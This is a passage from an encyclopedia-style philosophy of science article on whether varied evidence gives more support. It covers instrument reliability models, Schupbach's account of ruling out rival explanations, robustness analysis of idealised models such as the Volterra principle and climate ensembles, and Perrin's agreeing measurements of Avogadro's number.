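The reason is that repeating a measurement also tests the instrument. A randomiser that is positive only a fifth of the time seldom gives two positives, so two positives from one instrument raise the probability that it is reliable from 20 to 76 per cent. When there are two instruments, a reliable one is usually paired with a randomiser, which will usually report a negative when the reliable one reports a positive. Many cases with a reliable instrument therefore don't produce two positive reports.

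Bovens and Hartmann prove that two instruments are better exactly when

(1 − a)(1 − r) < ½.

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.64. If a and r were both 0.3, it would be 0.49, and two instruments would be slightly better. The values of h, p and q make no difference. Repetition is better when the scientist initially has little trust in the instruments and an unreliable one would seldom give a positive report.

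### What do unreliable instruments do?

The model depends heavily on the assumption that a bad instrument behaves like a die. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientists usually worry about systematic error instead. If an economist calculates the correlation between unemployment and the duration of unemployment benefits twice, using the same command on the same data, the answers will match. Their agreement is no reason to think that long benefits cause unemployment, because a hidden common cause would affect both calculations in the same way.

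Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a biased source that gives either always positive or always negative reports. The number a becomes the probability that an unreliable source always reports positively. With the figures used above, a first positive report raises the probability of H from 50 to 65 per cent. A second from the same instrument leaves it at 65, while a second from a new instrument raises it to 77. In this model, two fully independent sources are always better than one source used twice.

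Real instruments are often only partly independent. In 2011 OPERA, a physics experiment, appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. ICARUS checked the result with its own detector but used the same neutrino beam from CERN. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, he found that more independent sources sometimes gave a hypothesis less support, though only if the sources had less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces this result to an inconsistent measure of how independent the sources are. With a simpler measure, Claveau's counterexamples disappear, though the earlier ones remain.

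Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, tried a description of instruments that is closer to ordinary research. Their reliable sources make occasional random errors. Their biased sources lean towards positive reports without always giving them, as a trial might if its sponsor hoped for a certain result. The exceptions then come back:

| Model | A reliable source | An unreliable source | Can one source used twice beat two independent sources? |
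|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens and Hartmann | Is always right | Answers at random | Yes |
| Claveau | Is always right | Always gives the same answer | No |
| Osimani and Landes | Makes random errors | Leans towards a positive answer | Yes |

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish the independence of sources from the independence of the consequences they report on, and find exceptions to the thesis even when a source is probably reliable. Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true and a single source has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. If the source is unreliable, there is a 33 per cent chance that it always answers yes. Each consequence of the claim occurs 33 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false.

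A first positive report raises the probability of the claim to 79 per cent. If the source then reports on the same consequence again, the probability doesn't change. If it instead reports that a different consequence has also occurred, the probability drops to 67 per cent. Even a true claim would seldom produce both consequences, so the second positive report suggests that the source always answers yes. The probability that it does rises from 8 per cent to 39 per cent after the first report, and to 67 per cent after the report on a different consequence.

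Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb", though it held for most of the combinations of numbers they examined in this comparison. The value of varied evidence therefore depends on which kind of error a scientist suspects. Using the same instrument again is a good way to detect random errors but won't reveal a constant bias.

### Ruling out rival explanations

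Schupbach thinks philosophers have focused too much on independence. On his account, a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. It can do this when we would expect the result to appear again under the favoured explanation but to be absent under the rival.

Brown's investigation is an example. He first saw the motion in pollen from *Clarkia pulchella*, a plant with unusually large, cylindrical granules. After ruling out currents and evaporation, he suspected the motion was peculiar to this pollen. He tried pollen from other plants, and their granules moved too, though they had different shapes. That left explanations that applied to all pollen, such as a sexual drive, or to all organic matter, such as a vital force. Brown then ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and the dust also moved.

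Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Albert Einstein published the molecular explanation in 1905. Perrin reviewed all these experiments and concluded that the cause of the motion had to be movements within the fluid itself. Many of the experiments were nearly identical, but each was worth doing because it changed the one thing on which some rival explanation depended.

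The effect is easy to calculate with invented figures. Suppose that after the pollen experiments molecules have a probability of 10 per cent, a vital force 60 per cent, and explanations nobody has thought of 30 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only one of these can be right. If molecules are responsible, mineral dust will certainly move. If a vital force is responsible, it will not. If the cause is something else, the chance is 50 per cent. When the dust moves, the probability of molecules becomes

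0.10 / (0.10 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.40.

If Brown had instead tried yet another pollen, and all three explanations had led him to expect it to move, the probability of the molecular explanation would have stayed at 10 per cent. Schupbach proves that the favoured explanation gains more when the eliminated rival was more plausible and fitted the earlier results better. He also covers explanations that could both be true, such as molecules and a vital force. These compete because either would be enough to explain the motion.

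This account and the product rule are compatible, because both are cases of a rule that does not require independence at all:

new odds = old odds × P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | H is false, and E₁).

Here the old odds already take account of E₁. If the results are conditionally independent, E₁ drops out of the fraction and leaves the ordinary likelihood ratio. If they are not, the fraction can still be large. If pollen has moved and molecules are not responsible, mineral dust has only a one in six chance of moving, so the ratio is 6, and odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9. The same rule explains the detective's difficulty. Given the blond hair, type A blood has a probability of one third if the murderer is from La Jolla and is certain otherwise, so the ratio is one third.

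Bovens and Hartmann had already objected to an earlier theory of this type by the philosopher Paul Horwich. A recent tick bite and a characteristic rash distinguish Lyme disease from other illnesses better than fever and vomiting do, but they argued that it seems odd to call the first pair more varied for that reason, and odder still to call a single symptom more varied than another. This is a fair objection to the word "varied", but a doctor choosing which symptom to look for next needs to know which one would settle the diagnosis, whether or not that counts as variety. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, a later paper, reports that Horwich's approach does vindicate the variety-of-evidence thesis, but only within a fairly narrow domain. Schupbach also applies his account to agreement among idealised models, an extension that the philosopher Margherita Harris has criticised.

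### What a scientist would have to know

The definitions make very different demands:

| Definition | What a scientist has to know | What the results alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different physical procedures | How each method works, from preparing the sample onwards | Nothing |
| Different assumptions | What each interpretation takes for granted and how secure it is | Very little |
| Unconditional independence | How often the results occur separately and together | Everything, given enough cases |
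| Conditional independence | The same frequencies, separately for true and false claims | Very little, unless some answers are known |
| Confirmational independence | Whether one result changes the likelihood ratio of the other | Very little, unless some answers are known |
| Independent reliability | Whether the methods could fail for a common reason | Random errors, through repetition, but not a constant bias |
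| Schupbach's account | Which rivals remain and what each would lead one to expect | Whether a known rival survives, but not whether the list is complete |

Unconditional independence is the only kind that a scientist can check fully from the results, and good methods should fail that check. Conditional independence is much harder to check. Suppose a chemist runs two tests on 200 wells and they agree on 190. Both tests may be accurate, or both may have used the same dirty bottles. The chemist can't tell which from the counts, because any set of counts is consistent with the first test never being wrong. In that case, the first test has no errors that could be correlated with the second test's errors.

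Wells whose contents are known would also help show whether the two tests are independent. If both tests give false positives on the same clean wells more often than chance would explain, they share a source of error. Without such wells, a scientist has to rely on how the methods work and where their samples came from to argue that the tests are independent, and that argument can be wrong.

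## When several idealised models agree, is that evidence?

A chemist can check two doubtful tests on wells whose contents are known, but an ecologist has no comparable way to check two models of one population. Levins relied instead on agreement between the models. His best example of a robust theorem concerned the niche, the range of conditions in which a species can live.

### Three models of a niche

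The theorem is that an uncertain environment leads species to evolve broad niches, while an environment that is varied but predictable leads them to specialise. Levins derived it in three ways.

The first model has two environments, say wet and dry. Each type of organism is a point on a graph of its fitness in one against its fitness in the other, where fitness is the factor by which the type multiplies in a generation. If the environments are similar, an intermediate type does well in both and evolution favours it. If they are very different, the intermediate type does badly in both, and the outcome depends on how the organisms encounter the two environments.

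Suppose that wet specialists double in wet conditions and shrink to a fifth of their number in dry ones. Dry specialists do the reverse, and the intermediate type shrinks to 80 per cent in both. If every plant has roots in both wet and dry soil, and 60 per cent of the soil is wet, each type's fitness is a weighted average of its fitness in the two soils. Wet specialists multiply by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28 in each generation, while an even mixture of the two specialists, which biologists call a polymorphism, multiplies by only 1.1. But if whole years are either wet or dry, the results of successive years multiply. After six wet years and four dry ones, the wet specialists are down to 2⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about a tenth of their original number. A population that stayed an even mixture would have multiplied by 1.1 every year and grown to 2.6 times its original size.

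The second model allows any number of environments and any shape of fitness curve. Levins assumed only that the area under the curve is fixed, so a population that does better in one environment must do worse in another. When each organism meets every environment, the population does best by putting all its fitness into the most common one. When conditions vary over time, it does best by maximising the average logarithm of fitness, because logarithms turn products into sums. Let P(s) be the frequency of environment s and W(s) the fitness there. Moving a little fitness to s raises the average logarithm in proportion to P(s)/W(s). At the best distribution, moving fitness between environments cannot help, so P(s)/W(s) must be the same everywhere, and W(s) must be proportional to P(s). A population that meets wet, mild and dry years 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time should divide its fitness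 in those proportions. A more variable environment therefore favours a flatter, broader curve.

These two models identify the best population but don't show that natural selection would produce it. Levins therefore added a third model, in which fitness depends on one gene with two versions. Each individual carries two copies of the gene, so there are three genotypes, and the rules of inheritance limit how a population can combine them. If every individual experiences both environments, both versions of the gene persist only when individuals with one copy of each are fitter on average. If each individual lives in just one environment, and neither environment is too rare, selection can favour keeping both versions even without that advantage.

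The three models differ in whether there are two environments or a continuum, whether success in one environment helps in another, and whether they include genes. But in all of them, the best population in an uncertain environment is the one with the highest average logarithm of fitness. This is because growth multiplies, so one disastrous year can cancel several good ones. Biologists have good reason to believe that real populations grow this way, so the models' agreement probably isn't caused by their simplifications.

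Levins rejected the theorem that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. That theorem also followed from two models with a shared core, but the core was an unintended effect of the equations. In both cases the models agree because they share a core, and we need knowledge of biology to tell which core to believe.

### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that Levins seemed to be confirming claims about nature without observing it. Suppose several models all imply a result R. If at least one of them is true, R must be true. But if they are all false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement does not prove R. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, pointed out that robustness analysis therefore seems to fail exactly when modellers turn to it,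 which is when all their models are idealised and so false.

False models that agree on a false result are easy to find. One model of falling objects might have gravity stay constant, and another might have it weaken with height. If both leave out the air, both imply that a hammer and a feather dropped together will land together, but in air the hammer lands first.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most scientific models are partly true and partly false, and that the problem is to find out what follows from the true part. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a part V, which varies. If C and V₁ together imply R, C and V₂ together imply R, and so on, then

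C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) imply R.

If the V's cover every possibility, C implies R by itself. For example, if R follows both when prey can hide and when they cannot, then whether they can hide does not matter. If the V's leave out some possibilities, confidence that C implies R should still increase with the range they cover. Levins was content to conclude that C usually implies R, which he thought unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology.

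In practice, the alternatives rarely cover everything. A modeller who lets prey hide must choose one of infinitely many formulas for hiding. The reply also changes what the agreement is supposed to support, from R, which Orzack and Sober were asking about, to Levins's conditional claim that if C holds, so does R. Concluding that R is true still requires evidence for C. Levins accepted this, and wrote that observation enters both in the choice of the core and in later tests of what follows from it. The two models of falling objects do support the conditional claim that a hammer and a feather land together where there is no air, which an astronaut showed on the Moon in 1971.

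### The Volterra principle

Weisberg rebuilt robustness analysis around conditional claims of this kind. Modellers first look for a result common to a varied set of models, then for the shared structure that produces it. They interpret both as descriptions of real systems. Finally, they vary the models further to find out when the structure stops producing the result. This gives a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow". Weisberg's example was the Volterra principle.

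During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and fishery statistics showed a shift from prey fish towards predators. When fishing recovered after the war, the proportions shifted back. Some critics disputed the statistics, but the mathematician Vito Volterra offered an explanation in two equations, which Alfred Lotka also proposed:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP.

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey would grow at rate r if there were no predators, and the predators would die off at rate m if there were no prey. The number a measures how readily predators catch prey, and b how many new predators each catch supports. Both populations are steady when

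V = m/(ab) and P = r/a.

Fishing, or a poison that kills both species, lowers r and raises m, so the steady number of prey rises and the steady number of predators falls. For example, if r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, the steady numbers are 500 prey and 100 predators. A poison that kills both at a rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, which gives 700 prey and 80 predators.

The predator population can hold steady only if there are enough prey for predator births to replace predator deaths, so when more predators die, they need more prey. The prey population holds steady when predators remove all of its natural increase. The poison removes part of that increase, so fewer predators are enough to remove the rest.

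In this model the populations cycle around the steady numbers forever, but their averages over a cycle equal those numbers. In the second equation, the predator population grows at a rate of abV − m per head. Since that population ends the cycle where it started, this rate must average zero, so V must average m/(ab). The same reasoning with the first equation gives the predators' average.

Weisberg then changed the model so that crowding slows the growth of the prey, replacing r with r(1 − V/K), where K is the number of prey the environment can support. The endless cycles disappear, so they were not robust, but the Volterra principle survives. The second equation is unchanged, so the prey still settle at m/(ab), while the predators now settle at (r/a)(1 − V/K). If K is 1,000, the populations settle at 500 prey and 50 predators without the poison, and at 700 and 24 with it.

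Weisberg also put a limit on how much each predator can eat and reported that the principle still holds. In *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017), the philosopher Räz found a single model that covers all these cases. In slightly rearranged form, with x for prey and y for predators, it is

dx/dt = r x f(x) − p(x) y

dy/dt = p(x) y − m y.

Here f(x) describes how crowding affects the prey's growth, and p(x) describes how much each predator gains from hunting. At equilibrium p(x) equals m, and the ratio of predators to prey is

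y/x = r f(x)/m.

Suppose predators gain more when there are more prey, and that crowding never speeds up the prey's growth. The poison raises m, so x must rise until p(x) matches it. As x rises, f(x) falls or stays the same. The poison also lowers r, so the ratio of predators to prey must fall.

The proof also helps show the principle's limits. If prey breed faster when there are more of them, as can happen in small populations, f(x) rises and the ratio may rise too. The proof also fails if predators gain less when prey are plentiful, which can happen when prey are toxic or interfere with hunting. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, had stated the principle for all two-species systems in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Räz objected that this is too broad, because a system can meet that condition whatever f(x) does.

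The number of predators may rise even when the ratio falls. Suppose that r is 2, f(x) is 1 − x/9 and p(x) is x/(1 + x), which limits how much each predator can gain, with both species counted in thousands. If a poison lowers r from 2 to 1.9 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.6, the equilibrium number of prey rises by 50 per cent and that of predators by 11 per cent. But this equilibrium is unstable, so the populations will not settle there, and their averages may be quite different. Räz raised the same difficulty about Weisberg's model that limits how much predators eat, in which the populations can cycle indefinitely.

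If the equilibrium is stable, a small dose of poison has the effect Volterra described. As long as predators gain more from more prey, the equilibrium is stable when x f(x)/p(x) falls as x rises. The equilibrium number of predators is r times that quantity, so at a stable equilibrium it must also fall as the number of prey rises. For small doses, this rules out Räz's view that the principle could fail even at a stable equilibrium.

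Given the general proof, Räz concluded that Weisberg's models were never really independent, and that they agree because they are special cases of one model. Once the theorem is proved, more examples of the same kind add no support to it, though earlier examples may have prompted the search for a proof. A general model is not always available, however. Volterra found it hard even to state the principle for larger communities, where one species may eat a second and be food for a third. Weisberg and Reisman also simulated individual animals with rules that involved chance, and the principle appeared there too. Räz's proof covers only differential equations, so these simulations support the principle in cases the proof does not cover.

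Weisberg denied that agreement between models confirms a robust theorem. He thought the theorem's support came from "low-level confirmation", the evidence that a type of mathematics can represent a type of system. If biologists have successfully described populations with coupled differential equations, they have some reason to expect that what follows from such equations will also hold for populations. This answers the charge that robustness analysis uses no observations, but the evidence it relies on is very general. As Räz reports, Houkes and Vaesen concluded that a robust result is only as credible as the family of models it comes from.

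### Which assumptions are responsible?

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni made a stronger claim in their work on economic models. They divided a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that interests the modeller. Galilean assumptions set aside other influences, as when a physicist ignores friction. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics manageable, as when a modeller assumes that a predator's catch increases in proportion to the number of prey.

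If a result fails when a modeller relaxes a Galilean assumption, they learn that another influence matters, but if it fails when they change a tractability assumption, it may have been an artefact. Economists therefore often replace one unrealistic formula with another and check that the result stays the same. Kuorikoski and colleagues argued that modellers can treat the models as roughly independent if they have no reason to expect different tractability assumptions to cause the same error. Agreement between the models should then increase their confidence that the result comes from the mechanism.

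The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that modellers usually replace only some of their false assumptions, so the ones that remain in every model could still be producing the result. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness*, Justus (2012) examined several formal versions of the argument that agreement among models is evidence, paying particular attention to models of ecosystems and the global climate, and found that a sound basis for it was hard to find.

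Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, went further and attacked the comparison with measurement. Suppose that someone steps on several scales from different manufacturers, and all of them show 300 pounds. A true weight of 300 pounds would explain the agreement, because it acts on every scale. Otherwise, several unrelated faults must have produced the same wrong number. Real fish do not act on a model in this way. Even if fishing really does favour the prey, that fact does not cause two sets of equations with false assumptions to agree about it, so something else must explain their agreement.

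Not every agreement in mathematics has an explanation either. Räz borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. The thirteenth digits of π and e are both 9, and as far as anyone knows this is a coincidence.

Harris also argued that the models cannot be conditionally independent in the way the argument requires. Suppose an ecologist knows that a poison helps the prey in a certain lake, but does not know why and has little idea whether a given pair of equations will imply this. Once the ecologist learns that one model implies it, they will expect another model with the same core to imply it too. The probability of the second result has changed, even though the ecologist already knew the truth about the lake. The results are dependent because the models share a core, which may also be what makes their agreement interesting.

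If the ecologist instead knew the theorem itself, that the result really depends on the core, the first model's success would be less surprising, and the ecologist would learn less from it about the second. Harris considered this a more plausible requirement but argued that it is not met in most cases either. For example, two formulas for how a full stomach limits hunting may distort a model in similar ways, so learning that one is harmless makes it more likely that the other is too.

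Dependent results can still provide some evidence, as the general rule for updating odds allows. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts Harris's criticism on this point but maintains that robustness can still increase confidence slightly. High confidence would require showing that the result does not depend on any of the false assumptions.

An invented example shows how a small increase is possible. Suppose a modeller believes that exactly one assumption is responsible for a result. The modeller assigns a probability of 40 per cent to the core, 30 per cent to the assumption that prey cannot hide, and 30 per cent to the formula for hunting. Someone then derives the same result with prey that can hide. This rules out the hiding assumption and raises the core's probability to 40/70, or about 57 per cent. If the modeller had already given the hiding assumption a probability of zero,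 the new derivation would not have changed the core's probability.

Lehtinen proposes similar rules. A modeller should become more confident in a component when it helps to produce the result in a new combination, and should stop attributing the result to an assumption when the result appears without it. The gain is largest when modellers seriously suspected that the assumption they dropped was producing the result. Repeating the same derivation, unlike repeating an experiment, adds nothing.

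McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a more basic objection in 2025. Whether a set of assumptions implies a result is a matter of logic. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical truth, so a new derivation cannot change any probability. Lehtinen replies that real modellers do not know in advance what their equations imply, so they learn something when they find out. That seems right, since otherwise nobody could learn anything from a long calculation. But all they learn from the derivation is a fact about the equations.

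### Climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into cells and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Individual clouds are smaller than the cells, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. Research groups run the same scenario for future emissions on an ensemble of many models and compare the results. The models consistently show that adding carbon dioxide warms the earth's surface, though the amount of warming varies from model to model.

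Modelling groups borrow code from one another, build new models from old ones and rely on many of the same published formulas. Suppose ten models predict that a region will become drier, and each prediction, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten were independent, their combined ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if each was built from one of three earlier models, and models built from the same one always agree, the combined ratio is only 2³, or 8. Even models with no code in common may share an error, because no group had the computing power to represent some process in enough detail, or because nobody knew it mattered.

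In 2011, the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that agreement among the climate models of the time did not by itself make a prediction likely to be true, or justify much more confidence in it.

Elisabeth Lloyd was more favourable, but her notion of "model robustness" included much more than agreement. As Lehtinen describes it, she counted evidence for the models' core, for their auxiliary assumptions and for their results, along with evidence that carbon dioxide and temperature are connected. Scientists can check such a model's many different predictions against many kinds of data, and Lloyd argued that this variety of evidence supports the core. Lehtinen objects that the same evidence would support the core even if there were only one model. Eric Winsberg similarly said that Parker, unlike Lloyd, was asking what agreement itself contributes.

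Lehtinen himself argues that agreement can help evidence for one result to support another. In an earlier paper, he accepted Orzack and Sober's argument that robustness does not affect the direct evidence for a result, but pointed out that real models have many results, some of which scientists can test. Suppose that one climate model reproduces the past century's warming and predicts more. Its forecast might depend on a false assumption about clouds that had no effect on its account of the past, in which case its success with the past would be no reason to trust the forecast. If a second model, with the same treatment of carbon dioxide but different assumptions about clouds and ice, also reproduces the past and makes the same forecast, it becomes more likely that both results depend on carbon dioxide. The temperature record then supports the forecast more strongly.

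The argument has two weak points. If both models share a false assumption, that assumption could still be responsible for the forecast. And if modellers adjusted the models to match the temperature record, the match is weaker evidence for the core.

The record would no longer favour the core in this way if someone reproduced the past warming without any increase in carbon dioxide. Climate scientists have tried this in control runs, which leave out the extra carbon dioxide. According to Lehtinen, such runs typically fail to reproduce the observed rise of about 1 °C. The result is therefore not robust when the core is missing, which counts against explanations that rely on the sun or on natural variability alone.

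Winsberg also used Schupbach's account to defend inferences from climate models. On that account, a new result counts when it rules out a rival explanation. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues against extending the account to models. When Brown saw mineral dust moving in water, the experiment counted against a vital force in the real granules. But when a model with a new formula for clouds still shows warming, modellers learn that the old formula was not what made the earlier models warm, and they learn nothing about a process that all the models leave out. Lehtinen adds that Schupbach's proof requires modellers to be almost certain that the next model will give the same result if the models' shared core is responsible. They could be that certain only if they already thought the changed assumption hardly mattered, and then they would learn little from changing it.

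These limits are one reason scientists who estimate how much the earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled also use temperature records and evidence from ancient climates.

### From the core to the real world

The support that a result gets through the core is the probability that the core is true of the system in question, multiplied by the probability that the core, if true, would bring about the result there. Agreement between models can raise only the second probability.

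Suppose observations give the core a probability of 70 per cent and, after seeing one model, a modeller thinks there is an even chance that the core would bring about the result. The product is 35 per cent. If several more models raise the second probability to 90 per cent, the product rises to 63 per cent. But if the core has a probability of only 10 per cent, the same models raise the product from 5 per cent to 9 per cent, and more models with that core could never raise it above 10 per cent. The result might still be true for other reasons, but the models' agreement would not be evidence of that.

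The second probability also depends on what the models leave out. A hundred models could establish beyond doubt that a hammer and a feather dropped together in a vacuum land at the same time, but predicting how they fall in a garden would still require accounting for air resistance.

An argument from models therefore has at least two steps, one from observations to the core and one from the core to the result. Agreement between models can give the second step several lines of support, like the fibres in Peirce's cable, but the first step still depends on evidence from outside the models.

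## When several kinds of measurement agree, what does it show?

Unlike models, measurements are themselves evidence about the world, so philosophers who defend robustness usually cite them, especially those Perrin used to argue that molecules exist.

### Perrin's numbers

At the start of the twentieth century, some physicists and chemists still treated molecules as a convenient fiction and preferred to describe matter in terms of energy. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, tried to change their minds by collecting every method he knew for determining Avogadro's constant, N. This is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule, which is about 2 grams of hydrogen or 32 grams of oxygen.

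In his own main experiment, specks of resin played the part of giant molecules. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their random motion spreads them out. If moving water molecules jostle a suspended grain, grains should thin out in the same way, but over a tiny distance, because each is so much heavier than a molecule of air. Perrin made an emulsion of gamboge, a dried plant resin, used a centrifuge to separate out grains of equal size, and counted them at different heights under a microscope. If there are n₀ grains at one level and n at a level h higher, the gas laws imply

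N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (wh),

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and w the weight of a grain less the lift it gets from the water. Perrin could measure everything on the right. For grains 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre across and 1.2 times as dense as water, the number should halve about every 0.043 millimetres if N is 6 × 10²³, and every 0.036 millimetres if N is 7.05 × 10²³. He arrived at 7.05 × 10²³.

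He also followed single grains as they wandered. Einstein had calculated that the average squared distance a grain moves in one direction in time t is

x² = RTt / (3πNζa),

where ζ is the viscosity of the liquid and a the radius of the grain. This gave 7.15 × 10²³. Perrin then set his results beside other people's:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ | What the calculation assumed |
|---|---|---|
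| Viscosity of gases | about 6 | Compressing a gas reveals how much room its molecules take up |
| Thinning of an emulsion with height | 7.05 | Visible grains obey the gas laws |
| Displacement of grains | 7.15 | Einstein's formula, including the ordinary law of drag |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 | Grains have as much energy of rotation as the theory predicts |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 | The law of drag holds even for single molecules |
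| Movement of ions in water | 6 to 15 | The law of drag holds for ions, which are as big as atoms in a solid |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 | Air molecules scatter the light, and dust doesn't |
| Droplets that form on ions | 6 to 9 | The drops do not evaporate, and the smallest charge belongs to one ion |
| Charged dust in air | 6.4 | The grains are all close to an average size |
| Charge of radium's alpha rays | 6.2 | Each alpha particle carries two elementary charges |
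| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 | Each atom that breaks up emits one alpha particle |
| Helium that radium gives off | 7.1 | Each alpha particle becomes one atom of helium |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 | Electrons in a metal have the same average energy as gas molecules |

Some of these estimates are very rough. The one based on the brightness of the sky came from a single comparison on Monte Rosa, where an observer named Sella found the sun five million times brighter than the sky overhead. The fewer molecules there are in a given mass of air, the more light they scatter, so N can be calculated from this ratio. But Sella had not separated the colours, and the result was uncertain by a factor of five.

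The methods are also not all independent. Three of them use Ernest Rutherford's count of the alpha particles that a gram of radium emits in a second, and their values of N are proportional to that count. Rutherford counted in two ways, by electrical pulses and by flashes on a screen, and the counts agreed to within 1 or 2 per cent. But his figure of 34 billion was about 7 per cent too low, which lowered all three values. Many of the other methods use the same law of drag.

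The modern value of N is 6.022 × 10²³, so Perrin's preferred figure was 17 per cent too high. The exact match between his emulsions and the decay of radium was therefore partly luck. The decay calculation took radium's half-life to be 2,000 years, but it is about 1,600. That error raised the answer by a quarter, and the low count of alpha particles partly offset it. In the emulsion experiment, the weight of a grain depends on the cube of its radius, so underestimating the radius by 5 per cent would produce the whole excess. Einstein noticed that Perrin's value was higher than the one Max Planck had derived from radiation, suspected the size of the grains, and asked Perrin to check it.

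None of this weakened the case for molecules much. The case depended on the methods agreeing much better than they would have if molecules did not exist, which did not require knowing N to within 17 per cent.

### The argument from coincidence

The philosopher Wesley Salmon made Perrin's work the standard example of an argument from coincidence. One can set it out in four premises and a conclusion:

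1. Methods based on very different phenomena gave values of N within a small factor of one another.
2. If molecules exist and the methods work roughly as intended, such agreement is what one would expect.
3. If molecules do not exist, there is no reason for the calculations to agree.
4. Nothing else explains the agreement, such as a shared error or a wish to match a known answer.
5. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that molecules exist.

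Salmon thought of this as reasoning to a common cause. If two students hand in the same essay, a teacher looks for a source that both copied, because two people rarely write the same thousand words by chance. Stegenga and Menon quote Salmon as writing that the agreement about N "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

An invented calculation shows roughly how strong the argument is. Suppose that if molecules did not exist, each method could give anything from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, with every power of ten equally likely. The chance that four more methods would land in the same power of ten as the first is then (1/15)⁴, or about 1 in 50,000. If the chance of that agreement is one half when molecules do exist, the likelihood ratio is about 25,000. Nobody can defend the figure of fifteen powers of ten, but even with only three the ratio is about 40. Counting the three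 radium methods as one would still leave more than the five methods this calculation uses.

Perrin gave some evidence that people had not adjusted their results to match. The calculation from helium appeared only after he had published his own research, so neither could have influenced the other, even unconsciously.

Nancy Cartwright drew a narrower conclusion in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She held that Perrin had inferred the most probable cause of what he saw, and that one can accept a cause without accepting the theory that describes it. This caution is sensible because the infrared method gave an answer close to the others even though it relied on treating the electrons in a metal as an ordinary gas, which turned out to be wrong. The agreement supported the claim the methods had in common, that matter comes in countable pieces, but not necessarily the other assumptions behind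 each method.

Hacking's argument about microscopes, from the same year, relies on a similar coincidence. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets show small dark spots, and biologists wanted to know whether the preparation or the instrument had produced them. They put the platelets on a fine grid with labelled squares and looked at the same cells with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image quite differently. The spots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares.

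Hacking noted that this match is convincing even without a theory of what the spots are. A matching pattern is also stronger evidence than a matching answer to a yes-or-no question. If each microscope showed one spot at random in one of a hundred squares, the two would agree 1 per cent of the time. If each showed three spots in three different squares, all three would match about once in 160,000 times. But the microscopes looked at the same prepared cells, so their agreement cannot show that the spots were there before the cells were prepared.

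### Did Perrin really rely on agreement?

In 2009, Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims only to get observable things right, offered another reading of Perrin's work. Each way of calculating N takes the molecular theory for granted, since without it there is no N to calculate. On van Fraassen's reading, Perrin's achievement was to connect the theory's quantities to measurements and show that different measurements gave them the same values. Failing this test would count against a theory, but passing it doesn't oblige anyone to believe in things nobody can see.

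Perrin's text gives some support to this reading. Near the end, he pointed out that if two laws give N in terms of different measurable quantities, one can set the two expressions equal and eliminate N. The result is a relation between visible things, such as the radiation from a hot body and the thinning of resin in water. He called this the tangible part of molecular reality.

But the same step also answers the worry that the methods agree only because they all presuppose molecules. They could all have presupposed molecules and still given wildly different numbers. After N drops out, a connection remains between phenomena that had seemed unrelated, and molecular theory had led physicists to expect that connection. Perrin thought such varied evidence would strongly impress almost any unprejudiced person, and that it would now be difficult to reasonably oppose the molecular hypothesis. Van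 Fraassen's remaining objection is to believing in anything unobservable, whatever the evidence, so it is not specific to arguments from agreement.

Robert Hudson objected in *Seeing Things* (2014) that scientists trust a result because they have one method they understand well, and that agreement with poorly understood methods adds little. On Hudson's account, Perrin relied on his emulsion experiments and used them to judge the other methods.

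Perrin's treatment of his table is good evidence for this. He kept his own 7.05 as the most probable value instead of averaging the values. When he applied the law of drag to ions, silver gave about 8.5 × 10²³, but potassium gave 3 and caesium 2.5. Instead of lowering his estimate of N, Perrin concluded that either the law of drag was beginning to fail for such small particles or potassium ions were much smaller in water than potassium atoms are in the metal. He said that deciding between these would take a method that did not use the law. His table gives the range for ions as 6 to 15, which excludes the potassium and caesium values.

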